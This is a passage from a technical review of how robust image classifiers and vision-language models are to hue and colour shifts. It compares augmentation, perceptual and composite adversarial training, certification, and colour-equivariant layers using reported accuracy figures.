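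On unaltered pictures, augmentation lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points on ImageNet and 2.1 on CIFAR-100, and raised it by 4.1 on a set of car models. But the augmentation has to include hue changes to keep accuracy high on hue-shifted pictures. AugMix, a general method that blends several altered copies of each picture, reached 75.5% on unaltered flowers and only 16.0% on hue-shifted ones.

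A network can have high average accuracy across hues and still be vulnerable to an attacker who searches for bad ones. Suppose a network mislabels each picture at 5% of hue angles and labels it correctly at the rest. Its average accuracy is 95%, but an attacker who tries 100 random angles on a picture has a 99.4% chance of finding a bad one. Hosseini and Poovendran's search still cut the accuracy of their network trained on random colour shifts from 89.9% to 69.1%.

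### Training on perceptual distance

Laidlaw and colleagues kept adversarial training's worst-case search but replaced the pixel distance with LPIPS:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Here φ(x) is a list of a neural network's internal responses to the picture, rescaled so that layers of different sizes are comparable. These responses can come from the network being trained or from a separate one. LPIPS gives similar distances to different kinds of change that are about equally visible, so the same distance limit can be used for all of them.

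Their test with online workers supports this, with a correlation of 0.94 between the average LPIPS distance and the share of workers who called the two pictures different. But a blank screen separated the pictures for 250 milliseconds, so change blindness could have hidden some changes that were large enough to see.

The next table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The last column counts only pictures that the network labelled correctly under all five attacks tested, including ReColorAdv.

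| Training | Unaltered pictures | ReColorAdv | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Pixel changes (L∞) | 81.7% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| ReColorAdv | 90.1% | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

Perceptual training protected the network against attacks it had never seen, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures by 16.5 points. A developer worried only about ReColorAdv would do better to train on that attack, which did not reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures here. On CIFAR-10, perceptual training gave 71.0% accuracy against ReColorAdv, compared with 65.0% for direct training, but it again reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures more.

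Hue shifts were more harmful after perceptual training. In tests by Hsiung and colleagues on CIFAR-10, hue shifts changed 14.4% of the labels that an ordinary network had got right, compared with 23.0% and 27.7% for two perceptually trained networks. The limit on LPIPS in perceptual training probably excludes most strong recolourings, much as a pixel limit does. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to cover changes that people cannot see, whereas a hue shift can be obvious without changing the correct label.

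### Training on hue, saturation and other changes together

Hsiung and colleagues instead included hue and saturation explicitly. Their composite training combines six kinds of change:

- a hue shift of any angle;
- saturation multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3;
- contrast multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3;
- brightness raised or lowered by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1;
- a rotation of up to 10°;
- pixel changes of up to 4 levels out of 255 on ImageNet, or 8 on CIFAR-10.

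For each kind of change, the attack starts from a random setting and takes seven gradient steps to increase the loss. It applies the changes one after another, and the network then trains on the result. Training from scratch was unstable, so the researchers started from a network that had already been through pixel training.

The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The combined attack uses all the changes except the pixel changes.

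| Training | Unaltered pictures | Hue shift | Five changes combined | Pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 50.9% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| Pixel changes | 62.4% | 38.1% | 9.0% | 33.5% |
| Composite | 60.0% | 51.0% | 38.9% | 25.2% |

Hue shifts changed 17.7% of the correct labels from the network with composite training, about half the ordinary network's rate. But the network with composite training had fewer correct labels to begin with, so the two were equally accurate under hue shifts. Their accuracy under hue shifts was also similar on CIFAR-10, at 81.2% after composite training and 81.8% after ordinary training. For ResNet-50, composite training helps only when an attacker combines several changes or adds pixel noise. WideResNet-34, a wider network, did benefit against hue shifts alone on CIFAR-10, with 82.3% accuracy after composite training and 75.8% after ordinary training.

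The pixel training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 13.7 points, and the wider training lowered it by another 2.4. Training against colour changes alone might therefore reduce accuracy much less, but Hsiung and colleagues do not report such a network.

The researchers compared worst-case changes with random ones on CIFAR-10. They altered the training pictures at random and then used them for adversarial training. The best network trained this way had 54.6% accuracy under the five combined changes in random order, compared with 71.6% for composite training. The network trained on random changes may have seen less variety, because the researchers altered its pictures before training began.

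All these accuracies may be too high, because the tests again used only ten gradient steps per change.

### Proving that no hue shift changes the label

Testing individual hue angles always leaves others in between untested. Certification instead calculates limits on the network's output over a whole range of inputs. A verifier program starts with the lowest and highest possible value of each input and calculates, layer by layer, how far the scores can move. If the correct label keeps the highest score throughout the range, no change within it can alter the answer.

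Most verifiers take a separate range for each pixel value. A hue shift changes many pixel values together, but these independent ranges also cover combinations that no hue shift could produce. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, solved this by adding a layer in front of the network that takes the size of a hue shift and produces the recoloured picture. The verifier then needs a range for only that one input.

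Hue suits this approach because its conversion to RGB consists of straight lines. For the orange-brown pixel (200, 100, 50) from the earlier example, red after a hue shift is 50 + 150 × φ(h), where h is the new hue on a scale from 0 to 6 and

φ(h) = 1 − r(h − 1) + r(h − 2) + r(h − 4) − r(h − 5)

The function r(z), which many networks already use, is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The pixel's original hue of 20° gives h = 0.33, so φ is 1 and red is 200. After a shift of 60°, h is 1.33, φ is 0.67 and red is 150. After a shift of 120°, φ is 0 and red is 50, as in the earlier calculation.

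Wide ranges of hue shifts are still difficult to certify. If these verifiers certify a set of pictures in a single pass, the proof must also cover every blend of those pictures. An equal blend of the orange-brown pixel and its opposite hue, (50, 150, 200), is the grey (125, 125, 125). A single proof for shifts from 0° to 180° would therefore require the network to label a grey version of the picture correctly. Mohapatra and colleagues divide the range into short intervals and certify each separately.

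The table gives results averaged over 200 test pictures, converted to degrees. The last column gives the smallest shift that changed the label in a grid search over angles.

| Network | Certified with separate pixel ranges | Certified with the hue layer | Certified with the range divided | Smallest harmful shift found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 0.2° | 21° | 58° | 87° |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.4° | 24° | 108° | 118° |
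| Traffic signs, fully connected | 0.9° | 46° | 139° | 143° |
| Traffic signs, also trained on altered colours | 0.9° | 47° | 144° | 148° |

For the convolutional network, the certified hue shifts were on average only 10° smaller than the smallest harmful ones found. The certified saturation shifts averaged 0.31 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was also close to the smallest harmful shifts found.

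The researchers tested each picture against one randomly chosen wrong label, so the certified ranges apparently rule out a change to that label only. Ranges that ruled out every wrong label would be shorter. The researchers also certified hue and saturation separately, whereas the 2018 attack changes both at once.

Certification doesn't alter a network, so it doesn't directly reduce its accuracy, but in practice it restricted the choice of network. The CIFAR-10 networks were small and labelled only 60–70% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 93.6% for the VGG16 that Hosseini and Poovendran attacked. Progress after 2019 was apparently slow, since *OccRob* (2023) found only a few studies that verify robustness to changes of this kind, but many for norm-bounded changes.

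### Networks that share shapes across colours

Colour augmentation trains a network to ignore hue even where it is useful evidence. Lengyel and colleagues designed a layer meant to handle hue shifts without losing that evidence. An ordinary filter that has learned the edge of an orange petal does not automatically respond to the edge of a violet one. Their layer adds two copies of each filter, swapping the colour channels to rotate the colours by 120° and 240°, and stores the three versions' responses separately.

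If the hue of the whole picture shifts by 120°, the same responses appear in different slots. This property is called equivariance, and in symbols it is

Φ(Tx) = T′Φ(x)

where Φ is the layer, T shifts the hue and T′ moves the responses between slots. A layer is invariant if its output does not change at all, and in that case the information about hue is lost.

An artificial test shows how much losing colour information can lower accuracy. The networks had to name both the digit and its colour in images of handwritten digits in red, green or blue, with few training examples for some combinations. The ordinary network scored 71.6% and the equivariant one 91.4%. A network given grey pictures scored 24.2%. Even if it had recognised every digit, it would have had to guess the colour and would have scored about 33%.

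In a second test, each digit had a typical hue, and the researchers varied how far the hues spread around it. Once the standard deviation reached 48°, a network that ignored hue outperformed the equivariant one. Whether ignoring colour helps therefore depends on how consistent a class's colours are. Forests and deserts have more consistent colours than bedroom walls, so the best choice for a scene classifier may differ between categories.

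The next table compares accuracy on unaltered photographs with average accuracy over the hue shifts. The equivariant networks use the new layers in the first two of their four stages.

| Network | Flowers, unaltered | Flowers, shifted | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 13.4% | 69.7% | 54.7% |
| Ordinary, random colours | 68.8% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 67.1% |
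| Equivariant | 68.4% | 33.3% | 70.0% | 62.3% |
| Equivariant, random colours | 71.7% | 71.4% | 69.4% | 68.7% |

The new layers alone protected the networks less than random colours did. On flowers, accuracy peaked at shifts of 0°, 120° and −120°, the three rotations built into the filters, so an attacker could look for angles between them where accuracy was lower. The layers also need more computation. To use them in all four stages with the same number of parameters, the researchers had to narrow the network, and its accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures fell by 2.9 points.

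The trade-off did not appear in Singh and colleagues' flower results. Their network trained from scratch on flowers in natural colours lost most of its accuracy on grey pictures, but the one trained with random colours was slightly more accurate on unaltered flowers. A network can therefore depend heavily on colour even when other evidence would work as well. Random colours may also have made up for a shortage of training pictures, which would hide some of the loss of accuracy from ignoring hue.

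None of the studies of these four defences tested a scene classifier. The defences could reduce accuracy more for scenes than for objects, because many outdoor scenes have typical colours and similar layouts.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take a picture and a question and answer in words. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 32 of them in *ColorBench*, using 493 pictures with multiple-choice questions whose answers did not depend on colour. They made nine versions of each picture by shifting the hue 90°, 180° or 270° in the whole picture, the part the question was about, or the largest unrelated part. People removed changes that looked unnatural or were barely visible.

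A model passed on a picture only if it answered correctly for the original and all nine versions. InternVL2.5-78B did best, passing on 86.2% of pictures, while Gemini 2 Flash passed on 70.7% and GPT-4o on 46.2%. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's score rose to 69.9% and Gemini's to 73.6%. Larger models generally did better, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between size and score.

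Liang and colleagues treat a low score as sensitivity to colour, but other errors lower it too. Even if recolouring had no effect on a model, one that answered each question correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten answers right for only about 74% of the pictures (0.97¹⁰). Asking the same question ten times about the unaltered picture would have helped separate ordinary inconsistency from the effect of colour. The test also uses fixed hue shifts, so it does not measure how well a model resists a search for colours that cause errors.

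The models also had trouble using colour when they needed it. *ColorBlindnessEval* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on reading numbers in 500 pictures modelled on colour-blindness tests, and reported that they struggled. In a similar task in *ColorBench*, people scored 94.0%, GPT-4o 58.6% and most of the openly available models under 30%. Much stronger models have since replaced those in both studies, so these results describe the field in early 2025.

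Removing colour would not be a general remedy for these models. When Liang and colleagues converted the images for their colour questions to greyscale, accuracy fell on most tasks, but it usually rose on optical illusions and camouflaged objects, where colour is misleading.
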